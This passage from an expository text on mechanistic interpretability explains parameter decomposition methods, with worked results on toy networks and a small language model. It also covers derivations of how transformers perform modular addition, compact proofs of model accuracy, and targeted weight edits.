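| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Standard ways of factoring this matrix would give two parts, because the plane has two dimensions, and at least one part would mix several features. But the matrix is also the sum of three rank-one matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. For feature 1, V is (1, 0, 0) and U is (1, 0). If only feature 1 is present, the other two subcomponents multiply zeros, so we can remove them without changing the output. Parameter decomposition looks for sums in which each input needs only a few terms.

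The earliest version, *attribution-based* parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes it, the method split a network into components that could each span every layer. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the k highest-ranked, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. The paper notes that each component took up as much memory as the whole network, that the researcher had to guess k in advance, and that gradients often give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

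Their *stochastic* method replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents and the gradient estimates with random ablations. They tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms. In a network that compresses five features into two dimensions, it found five subcomponents that matched the five columns of the weight matrix in direction and came within 1% of their length. The attribution-based method had made them about 10% too short. When they inserted a matrix that passes the two compressed numbers on unchanged, the stochastic method used only two of its 20 available subcomponents to represent it, the fewest that can add up to such a matrix. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

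A third toy network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input. Both methods found 100 mechanisms in its input matrix, each spread over many neurons. The older method also split the output matrix into 100 components, whereas the new one found 50 subcomponents that are all active together and so amount to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen k. If they are right, the researcher's choice of k created mechanisms that the network did not have.

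### Causal importance and masks

The stochastic method and its *adversarial* successor of 2026 both define when the network needs a subcomponent by giving it a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 at each token position of each input. If g = 1, removing the subcomponent would change the output, and if g = 0, we should be able to remove any fraction of it without changing the output.

Measuring g directly would take too many ablations, so a second network, the *causal importance function*, is trained to predict it. The stochastic method used a tiny network for each subcomponent, with only the number V·x as input. The adversarial method uses one large transformer that receives the activations from every layer and position. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model it helps decompose.

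The predicted importance limits how much of each subcomponent an ablation may remove. A *mask* m multiplies the subcomponent:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1

If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, then m equals r and can take any value. If g is 0.6, m lies between 0.6 and 1. The masked matrix is

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ

where the importance of Δ is always 0. The decomposition succeeds if the network gives nearly the same output with W′ as with W for every choice of the r values.

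This is stricter than requiring that we can remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the score by 5, so both count as important.

The stricter requirement also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine making up a separate component for every text in the training data, chosen so that this component alone reproduces the network's output on that text. We could set its importance to 1 on that text and 0 on all others. With one more component to make the sum correct, this decomposition would reproduce the output perfectly on every training text. The non-linear alignment maps of the previous section could hide a lookup table in much the same way. Here, partial ablations reveal the lookup table because they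 leave many of the supposedly unimportant components switched on, and those components disrupt the output.

### The five losses

The adversarial method trains the subcomponents and the importance function together by minimizing a weighted sum of five losses:

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_Δ

Two of them use the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is 0 when they are the same.

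| Loss | What it measures | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output when an optimizer picks the most damaging r values it can find | Unimportant parts are removable even in the worst case |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence when the r values are random | Unimportant parts are removable in typical cases |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions | Each input needs few subcomponents |
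| Frequency minimality | An extra charge for subcomponents that are important often | Each subcomponent does one job |
| Δ penalty | The average squared entry of Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The adversarial loss is one of the two main additions to the stochastic method. With random r values, the errors from different subcomponents tend to cancel, so a decomposition can seem accurate on average even if it fails under particular ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without the adversarial loss could do worse than random guessing under such ablations. At each training step, the new method's optimizer takes three steps to increase the divergence, continuing from its earlier r values rather than restarting for each batch of texts.

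The other addition is the frequency loss, introduced because a rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms contribute the same vector U in response to different directions, their sum is U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, which is also rank one. The importance loss is no lower when they are separated, because either way one subcomponent is important at a time. For a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions in a batch, the frequency loss is proportional to s·log₂(1 + s). This expression is about 666 for a merged subcomponent that is important at 100 positions, but only about 567 in total for two separate ones that are important at 50 positions each.

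The exponent p in the importance and frequency losses falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A smaller p brings the sum of gᵖ closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance, but starting with a small p makes training harder. Bushnaq and colleagues regard finding a principled measure of simplicity as an open problem, and they do not claim that these losses are the best measures.

### A decomposed language model

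They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Excluding the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, the model has 24 weight matrices containing 28 million parameters, which they split into 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At a typical token position, 205 had nonzero importance. Even if all 205 belonged to MLP layers, where subcomponents are largest, they would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the original 24 matrices.

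The number of subcomponents in use does not depend much on how many the researcher provides. Runs with half, one, two and four times the standard number each had between 6,500 and 7,000 alive, counted by a somewhat different criterion. With transcoders, the number of active units grew almost in proportion to the number available, often because several narrow units replaced a broad one. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged a transcoder from about 4,000 to 32,000 units, 57% of the small version's units had more than one close match in the large one. For subcomponents, 2.7% of those in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest.

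Many subcomponents also have recognizable triggers. One in an attention layer's value matrix is important on "and", "or", "but" and "&". In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate the same part as the others. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder units on this test when importances below 0.1 were ignored.

Whether the subcomponents reproduce the model's behavior depends on what remains after ablation:

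| What remains of the decomposed matrices | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

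The last column gives the share of the original training run at which the model had the same loss. A figure of 11.8% means that the ablated model predicts text about as well as the original did when 11.8% of its training was complete. An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the (geometric) average probability of the correct token by only about a fifth, but it corresponds to most of the training run because loss falls slowly late in training. The conversion probably overstates the damage to this model because it trained on about 52 billion tokens, a large number for its size.

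For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier study that replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries and recovered 10%. They decomposed every layer and recovered between 8% and 27%, but they caution that the figures are comparable only if both models were trained with similar efficiency. On their own model, the decomposition achieved a lower loss than transcoders for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders had the same training objective. However, those transcoders failed when the inputs changed, while the decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition.

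### How much robustness is enough?

The figures in the table involve no adversary. When an optimizer searches for the most damaging way to ablate the unimportant subcomponents, the results are much worse:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. The ablated model is therefore worse than random guessing from 160 steps on. By the method's definition, no ablation of subcomponents with zero importance should disrupt the network. This one does, so subcomponents other than the 205 at a typical position must also matter there.

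This threatens one of the method's main attractions, that explanations of single inputs should combine. Suppose one set of subcomponents is enough to produce the network's output on one text, and another set is enough on a second text. If unimportant subcomponents are harmless, the union of the two sets works for both texts, because each set is harmless on the other's text. Researchers could then combine local explanations into larger ones, and eventually into an account of the whole network. But if some combinations are harmful, the union may fail.

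Bushnaq and colleagues accept their decomposition is less robust than they would like and think better search methods during training would help. But they argue that a good decomposition should not be completely robust. Superposition lets a network contain more circuits than it has neurons, and the idle circuits add a little noise to each computation. Imagine 1,000 idle circuits that each add or subtract 0.01 from a token's score at random. Together they usually shift the score by only about 0.3, because most of the noise cancels. An adversary could remove only the roughly 500 circuits that subtract, which would raise the score by about 5. Random ablations would almost never produce this combination. To withstand it, a decomposition would have to treat all 1,000 circuits as important on every input, and the explanation would no longer be short.

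They instead propose that a decomposition is robust enough for practical purposes if it withstands the ablations people are likely to perform. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove subcomponents that are important in texts about biology, and this choice would be very unlikely to match the noise in a text about something else. However, an ablation that damages the model on many unrelated texts would reveal a systematic fault. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is necessary.

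The argument from noise is sound, but it may not apply to these results. Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary use the same r values for a whole batch of 128 texts when they measured the divergence, to prevent it from exploiting the noise in single texts. Ablations that ruin the model's output across a batch look more like the systematic fault the researchers describe. But the optimizer could adjust at least one value for each of nearly 39,000 subcomponents, so it may have fitted the noise in that batch. Applying the same ablations to new texts would help settle this, because damage that depends on noise should mostly disappear.

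Noise also doesn't explain why the important subcomponents recover only 8% to 12% when they work alone. Bushnaq and colleagues reply instead that they could easily have made this figure almost perfect by training for it directly, but that the decomposition could then have reached it by cheating, as the lookup table does. This is a good reason not to judge decompositions by that score alone, but the important subcomponents still leave out most of what the model gained in the last 88% of its training.

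A researcher can use the practical standard in a functional reduction if they state it along with the role. A role already specifies a range of inputs and a tolerated error, and a claim about its total realizer can also specify a range of ablations. For instance, a researcher could claim that certain subcomponents are enough for the role when the others are intact or randomly weakened. This is weaker than claiming that the others play no part, but it can be tested.

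### Decomposing only what a role needs

A subcomponent is usually only part of a total realizer, because it belongs to a single matrix. A feature in the residual stream typically needs some subcomponents to write its direction and others to read it. Bushnaq and colleagues devised a way to group subcomponents from different matrices that tend to be important together, but they seldom used it. The method considers only importance at the same token position, so it could miss the connection between the query and key parts of an induction head, which may act at different positions.

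Decomposing the whole network also finds far more subcomponents than one role requires. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced a targeted version of the method for a chosen set of inputs, which could be the range stated in a role. Running the ordinary method on those inputs alone isn't enough, because a narrow set of inputs produces activations in only a few directions, and nothing constrains what the subcomponents do in the others. They may reproduce the output on the chosen inputs and still have arbitrary effects on other inputs.

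The targeted method therefore trains on chosen inputs and general text at the same time. Δ collects the mechanisms that the network never uses on the chosen inputs. On those inputs, an adversary may remove any amount of Δ, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. On general text, Δ always stays in place, and the importance loss discourages the subcomponents from contributing unless the network needs them there too. In the toy network that computes 100 functions, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three inputs and recovered exactly the three mechanisms in the input matrix that process them, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

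They then returned to the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed and targeted CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but failed on every other language they tried, with divergences of 2 or more. Some subcomponents had specific roles. One, for example, was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such subcomponents impaired the model's output on CSS but not on other languages.

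In a larger model with 12 layers, they targeted two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". They found 248 subcomponents, some of which were active on only one of the two prompts. Ablating those erased the corresponding completion, with a divergence below 0.01 on other text. When they ran the ordinary method on the two prompts alone, ablating any subcomponent had large side effects.

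They also tested whether U and V separate effects from causes. In each of two matrices, they swapped the U vectors of a subcomponent specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", rescaling them and leaving the V vectors unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence that they had found weights that realize the two associations, because the training did not optimize for such swaps and these were the only two pairs they tried. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorized phrases are an easy case.

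The targeted method's results depend on the chosen inputs. In the four-layer model, it found 77 subcomponents using the two import prompts, while the full decomposition had counted 1,708 as important on the same prompts. One reason for the difference is that the targeted method can merge mechanisms that are always active together on the chosen inputs, even if they are not on other inputs. To distinguish two mechanisms, a researcher has to include inputs on which only one of them is active.

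A network may also have two mechanisms that each suffice for the same output. The importance loss then favors keeping only one, and the targeted method moves the other into Δ. To look for such cases, Vigouroux and Sharkey compared the effect of ablating a subcomponent in the full model with the effect of ablating it in the circuit alone. If the damage is much smaller in the full model, something in Δ or among the inactive subcomponents is probably compensating. They first tried this on a toy network that they had forced to learn a copying task separately in each of two attention layers, and found that the decomposition had missed many of the duplicates. The test revealed no missing mechanisms for the import prompts but some signs of them for CSS. Ablating the CSS subcomponents to remove that ability might therefore leave part of it in place.

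## Explaining why the weights perform the role

After identifying which weights realize a role, a researcher still has to explain why they have that effect. In the third step of a functional reduction, the researcher does this by deriving the role from the weights, the activation function and the connections between layers. The researcher can check the derivation against the network's recorded behavior but cannot use that behavior as a premise, because the derivation has to explain it. As Endicott argued, the explanation also has to rely on parts that do not have the role themselves.

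Suppose a network adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it divides their sum by 113 and keeps the remainder. A researcher could test it on all 12,769 pairs and find no mistakes. This would show what the network does on this task, but not why. For the small equality network, the algebra explained why.

Why training produced the weights is a separate question. If we copied the finished weights into a new network, the copy would add equally well and the same derivation would apply, although nobody had trained the copy. The hand-set curve detectors are a real example of weights that work without having been trained.

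### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come closest to completing the third step with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. With a modulus of p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 6 = 9 becomes 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113 and found that the network turns addition into rotation.

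The embedding matrix places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's *frequency*. The network stores this position as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Turning by wa and then by wb is the same as turning by w(a + b), and a full turn leads back to the start, just as in modular addition. The angle-addition identities give the coordinates of the sum:

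cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last weights then compute a score for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so they can be weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1, so that w is about 51.4°. The number 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 6 has (0.62, −0.78). The identities give −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for the sine, so the score of answer c is −0.22cos(wc) + 0.97sin(wc):

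| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The correct answer, 2, scores 0.38 higher than the next best answer. With p = 113, a single frequency would leave a gap of only 0.0015 between the best answer and the next, because neighboring positions on the circle are so close. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the correct one, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies have equal weight, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

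The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the scores is mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing all frequencies other than these five lowered it.

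However, the identities require multiplying one cosine by another, and a ReLU neuron only adds up weighted inputs and cuts off negative results. Nanda and colleagues found the required products in the MLP layer's activations. Along ten directions that the last weights use, multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) account for 93% to 98% of the variance. They also fitted formulas with products of sines and cosines to the individual neurons, and the formulas fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. Both results come from recorded activations, so they show that the layer multiplies but don't explain how ReLU neurons could do so.

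### How ReLU neurons multiply

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing explanation for a slightly simpler kind of transformer. In Nanda and colleagues' network, attention varies with the input and does part of the multiplying. Yip and colleagues used p = 59 and fixed the attention at one half for each number, so the attention layer only averages the two embeddings and the MLP layer has to do all the multiplying.

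Write t for w(a + b) and A for cos(w(a − b)/2). Averaging the two cosines and the two sines gives

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = A cos(t/2)
½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = A sin(t/2)

The average thus points in the direction t/2, half the angle that the network needs. The MLP layer has to double this angle.

Each neuron in the layer has a *phase* f, an angle that determines its weights. Its incoming weights are cos(f) on the first average and −sin(f) on the second, so its input is A cos(t/2 + f). Its outgoing weight to answer c is cos(wc + 2f). Yip and colleagues found that, in the trained weights, the phase in a neuron's outgoing weights was almost exactly twice the phase in its incoming weights, and that the phases were spread roughly uniformly around the circle.

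These two facts about the weights are enough to derive the role. Suppose first that A is positive and write g for t/2 + f. The neuron's activation is A × ReLU(cos(g)), and its outgoing weight becomes

cos(wc + 2f) = cos(2g)cos(t − wc) + sin(2g)sin(t − wc)

If the phases are evenly spread, then for every neuron at g there is one at −g. The two have the same activation, but sin(2g) has opposite signs for them, so the second term cancels when the network adds up the neurons. In the first term, cos(t − wc) is the same for every neuron. What remains is that number multiplied by the sum of A × ReLU(cos(g))cos(2g), which doesn't depend on the answer c. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

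∫ ReLU(cos(t/2 + f)) cos(wc + 2f) df = ⅔ cos(t − wc) = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where f runs over the full circle. If A is negative, every neuron's input changes sign, which has the same effect as shifting all the phases by 180°. The outgoing weights depend on 2f, so this shift turns them by 360° and leaves them unchanged. The score of answer c is therefore proportional to |A| cos(w(a + b − c)). For c = 0, this means that the neurons, weighted by cos(2f), add up to a multiple of |A| cos(t).

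A network with finitely many neurons approximates the integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Even five neurons are enough for the example with p = 7. Their phases are 72° apart, and A is 0.22:

| Phase f | Input | After ReLU | Weight to answer 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.139 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.123 | 0.123 | −0.39 | −0.048 |
| 144° | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.86 | 0.184 |
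| 216° | 0.010 | 0.010 | −1.00 | −0.010 |
| 288° | −0.208 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.126 for answer 2. The same calculation gives 0.080 for answer 3, 0.077 for answer 1 and negative scores for the rest, so the network outputs 2. Each of the five neurons responds to a range of angles, and their arrangement produces the sum, though none of them adds numbers itself.

The trained networks come close to the ideal. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied in most detail, the sum over the neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The explanation fit some of the 151 networks they trained better than others. In 100 of them, every neuron's incoming and outgoing weights had the same main frequency, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those networks.

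### Testing the derivation's predictions

A derivation can make predictions that nobody had in mind when constructing it. This one predicts that the scores shrink when |A| is small, as they did in the example. But Yip and colleagues found that a formula with the factor |A| accounted for only 86% of the variance in the scores, while one without it accounted for 98%, so the derivation evidently left something out.

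They traced the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in the neurons' inputs, usually twice the first. Considered on its own, it adds a positive multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score. When A is near zero, cos(w(a − b)) is near −1, so the second frequency favors the correct answer just where the first one is weakest. For 3 and 6 with p = 7, cos(w(a − b)) is −0.90. The failed prediction thus led to a part of the mechanism that accuracy tests would never have revealed, because the network answers every pair correctly.

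The derivation also implies that ReLU isn't essential. Two neurons whose phases differ by 180° have the same outgoing weights and opposite inputs, so their contributions cancel if the activation function is odd (opposite inputs give opposite outputs) and add if it is even (opposite inputs give the same output). ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 has an odd part and an even part, and only the even part, |x|/2, contributes.

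He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this with a two-layer ReLU network for p = 23. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. The network still answered every pair correctly with |x|, x² or x⁴, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. This is strong evidence for the derivation, because training had optimized the weights only for ReLU.

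For the function x², He and colleagues proved an exact formula. If every frequency has equally many neurons, all of similar strength and with balanced phases, the score of answer c is proportional to

−1 + p/2 (if c = a + b) + p/4 (if c = 2a) + p/4 (if c = 2b)

with all the equalities modulo p. For 3 and 6 with p = 7, answer 2 gets 2.5, answers 5 and 6 get 0.75, and the others get −1. So the formula specifies not only the right answer but also which wrong answers come closest to it, namely twice either input.

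The derivation takes the spread of the phases as given. Explaining how that spread arises requires studying training. He and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of the network with small random starting weights. Each neuron begins as a mixture of frequencies that all grow during training. The frequency with a large initial strength and a close initial match between its incoming and outgoing phases grows fastest and eventually dominates the neuron. Because the starting phases are random, the phases of a large group of neurons end up covering the circle. Nanda and colleagues studied why their network suddenly began to answer unfamiliar pairs correctly, long after it had memorized the training pairs. They found that the circuit had formed gradually before the jump, and that the sudden improvement came when *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorized answers.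 The derivation doesn't use any of these findings about training as premises.

### Proof length as a measure of explanation

The five-neuron network also shows how an explanation can save work. We could check it for p = 7 by running all 49 pairs. But the neurons' combined output points in a direction that should equal t, and its error depends only on t/2 and repeats every 36°. Checking that short range shows that the error is always below 2°. The network would have to be off by 25.7°, half the distance between neighboring answers, to make a mistake. The same argument covers every odd modulus below 90, although for p = 89 there are 7,921 pairs to run. (With an even modulus, A can be zero, and then all the scores are equal.)

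In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure by asking how short a proof can show that a particular network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. A good explanation should let one prove a high accuracy with little computation.

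The test case was an attention-only transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Its single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. Even if the other three numbers are each only 1 lower, the largest gets about 53% of the attention.

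Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Each is a program that takes the weights and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. These are some of the averages for 151 trained networks:

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
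| Also using the way attention grows with a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention produces a weighted average, so a network that is correct on certain simpler inputs must also be correct on the inputs that mix them. The proofs in the last two rows need about the same amount of computation, but the better one uses the fact that some parts of the network barely vary with some of their inputs. This more detailed knowledge of the mechanism doubled the accuracy that could be proved. Among proofs that treat the attention scores as depending only on a number's size, the proven accuracy was higher for networks in which this was closer to true.

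The shorter proofs lost accuracy largely because of small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst way the resulting errors could combine. As with the idle circuits in parameter decomposition, random errors mostly cancel, but in the worst case they all add up. Here the gap between the typical and worst cases also grows with each matrix a vector passes through. After three 32-by-32 matrices of random noise, the worst case is about 180 times the typical case. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst case in combining the errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof useless. They suspect that often the only short explanation for why such noise stays small is that it's random.

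Proof length is therefore a one-sided measure. A short proof of high accuracy is very good evidence that the explanation is right and nearly complete, but the lack of one may be due to noise rather than poor understanding. For example, the rectangles in Yip and colleagues' explanation differ from the integral by 3% to 5%, but the best guarantee they could compute without running every input allowed errors of 48% to 70%. This bound shows that the neurons contribute something, since only a bound of 100% would be compatible with their contributing nothing. But it doesn't guarantee that the network answers correctly.

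The measure can also help decide between rival explanations. Two earlier groups had disagreed about how networks learn to compose permutations of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third account that combined elements of both, and turned all three into proofs. Their program builds an idealized network from the explanation, calculates the correct answer's margin over the other answers, and bounds how far the real network can deviate from the ideal. The program must never overstate the real network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false. With the new account, it ran three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This result is more informative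 than another comparison of ablations would be, but more than half of the networks still lack a strong guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations of any kind, since both accuracy and simplicity count in an explanation's favor. It also notes that a useful bound generally requires an explanation in terms of causes and mechanisms. But so far researchers have written these proofs by hand for each small network and task.

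*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work for language models. A *crosscoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but one set of dictionary entries describes the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the error of this description through the network:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer could magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 10 in each of four layers, the bound would multiply an early error by 10,000, even if the real error did not grow. Another part of the error arises when several dictionary entries affect the same neuron, because the proof considers only the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder for a model with 33 million parameters, the strongest entry supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total input from all entries. Adding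 a penalty in training raised this to 80% but made the crosscoder's description of the activations about 20% less accurate. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

A more modest aim is to prove that a property holds in a small neighborhood of one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention. For example, its method can certify that the positions receiving the most attention stay the same under every sufficiently small change to the input. Such a certificate is useful for checking an observation made on a single input, but it doesn't cover a role's whole range of inputs.

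### Closing a bracket in a language model

Nobody has explained how a language model handles ordinary text with a derivation like the one for modular addition. Bushnaq and colleagues' work on parameter decomposition shows how much is missing even for a simple task. The model they decomposed gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". They looked for the subcomponents that matter for this prediction while an adversary partly ablated the others, and kept 158.

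They then traced how information flows among these subcomponents. Attention in layer 1 moves information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", partly through a general habit of attending to earlier tokens and partly through subcomponents that respond to formatting. In layer 2, this information helps to trigger a query for an opening bracket or similar mark, which retrieves more detail about what kind it was. Two subcomponents in the MLP layers then contribute most directly to the closing bracket. Ablations in the full model support this account:

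| Ablated subcomponents | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Outputs of layer 1 attention at "v" | 0.015 |
| Outputs of layer 2 attention at "v" | 0.02 |
| Outputs of layer 3 attention at "v", except one that is nearly always active | 0.498 |
| The main MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| The main MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

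After the ablation in layer 2, the probability of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket of some kind, so layer 2 seems to supply the information about which kind.

Without the adversary, the search returned only 14 subcomponents. They predicted the bracket correctly on their own but failed completely when an adversary partly restored the subcomponents outside the set. The smaller set is easy to read and probably contains the main pathway, but it leaves out much of what the model uses. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this problem, because researchers usually find them without adversarial tests.

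Even the larger circuit is not an explanation in the sense of the third step. It is an *attribution graph*, in which each connection has a number for how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on this text:

attribution = gradient × activation of the earlier subcomponent × its causal importance

The gradient is the rate at which the later activation would change if the earlier one changed slightly, with the paths through other subcomponents blocked. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such a graph does not represent the functions connecting the subcomponents, and that one cannot compute the model's output from it alone.

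Attributions based on a state's value and gradients on one input can't always distinguish multiplication from addition. Suppose a state equals u × v, and on some input u is 2 and v is 3. Its value is 6, and its gradients with respect to u and v are 3 and 2. The state 3u + 2v − 6 has the same value and gradients on that input, so it has the same attributions, even though it only adds multiples of u and v. For the MLP layer in modular addition, this difference was what needed explaining.

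Attributions can also miss an influence entirely. The match detector from the beginning computes M = ReLU(1 − A − B). On the input (5, 3), A is 2 and B is 0, so 1 − A − B is −1 and M is zero. A slight change in A would leave M at zero, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, even though setting A to zero would switch M on. Bushnaq and colleagues give the similar case of an attention head whose softmax is saturated, meaning that one position already receives nearly all the attention.

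The weights of the 158 subcomponents are available, so someone could in principle derive the missing functions. But it is difficult to describe briefly what happens when many subcomponents feed into the same nonlinear neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that these interactions tend to be simpler than they might have been, but they leave working them out to future research.

### What a successful edit proves

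If we understand why certain weights have a certain effect, we should be able to change the effect by changing the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They wanted their model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, which meant predicting "o" after a colon that begins an emoticon but not after a colon in ordinary text. They found six subcomponents in a layer 2 MLP matrix that were active mainly on the first character of emoticons, and chose one to edit.

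A subcomponent UVᵀ adds (V·x)U to the residual stream. The edit kept V and replaced U with a negative multiple of the direction that raises the score of "o", because V·x is negative on emoticons. When the edited subcomponent was active, the model gave "o" a high probability. Multiples larger in magnitude raised that probability further and caused greater changes elsewhere.

To judge these side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to a weight matrix from examples. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. They say they picked a favorable task, for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. But they used the first editing method they tried, and it needed no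 training.

The success of this edit is good evidence about V, because the edited subcomponent would have produced "o" in the wrong places if it had often been active outside emoticons. But it is hardly evidence about the subcomponent's original effects, because the edit replaced U with a direction already known to raise the score of "o". The edit would have worked on any subcomponent with the same trigger, even one that had previously done nothing useful. The swap between "numpy" and "pandas" tested more, since each U vector had to produce its original effect in a new place.

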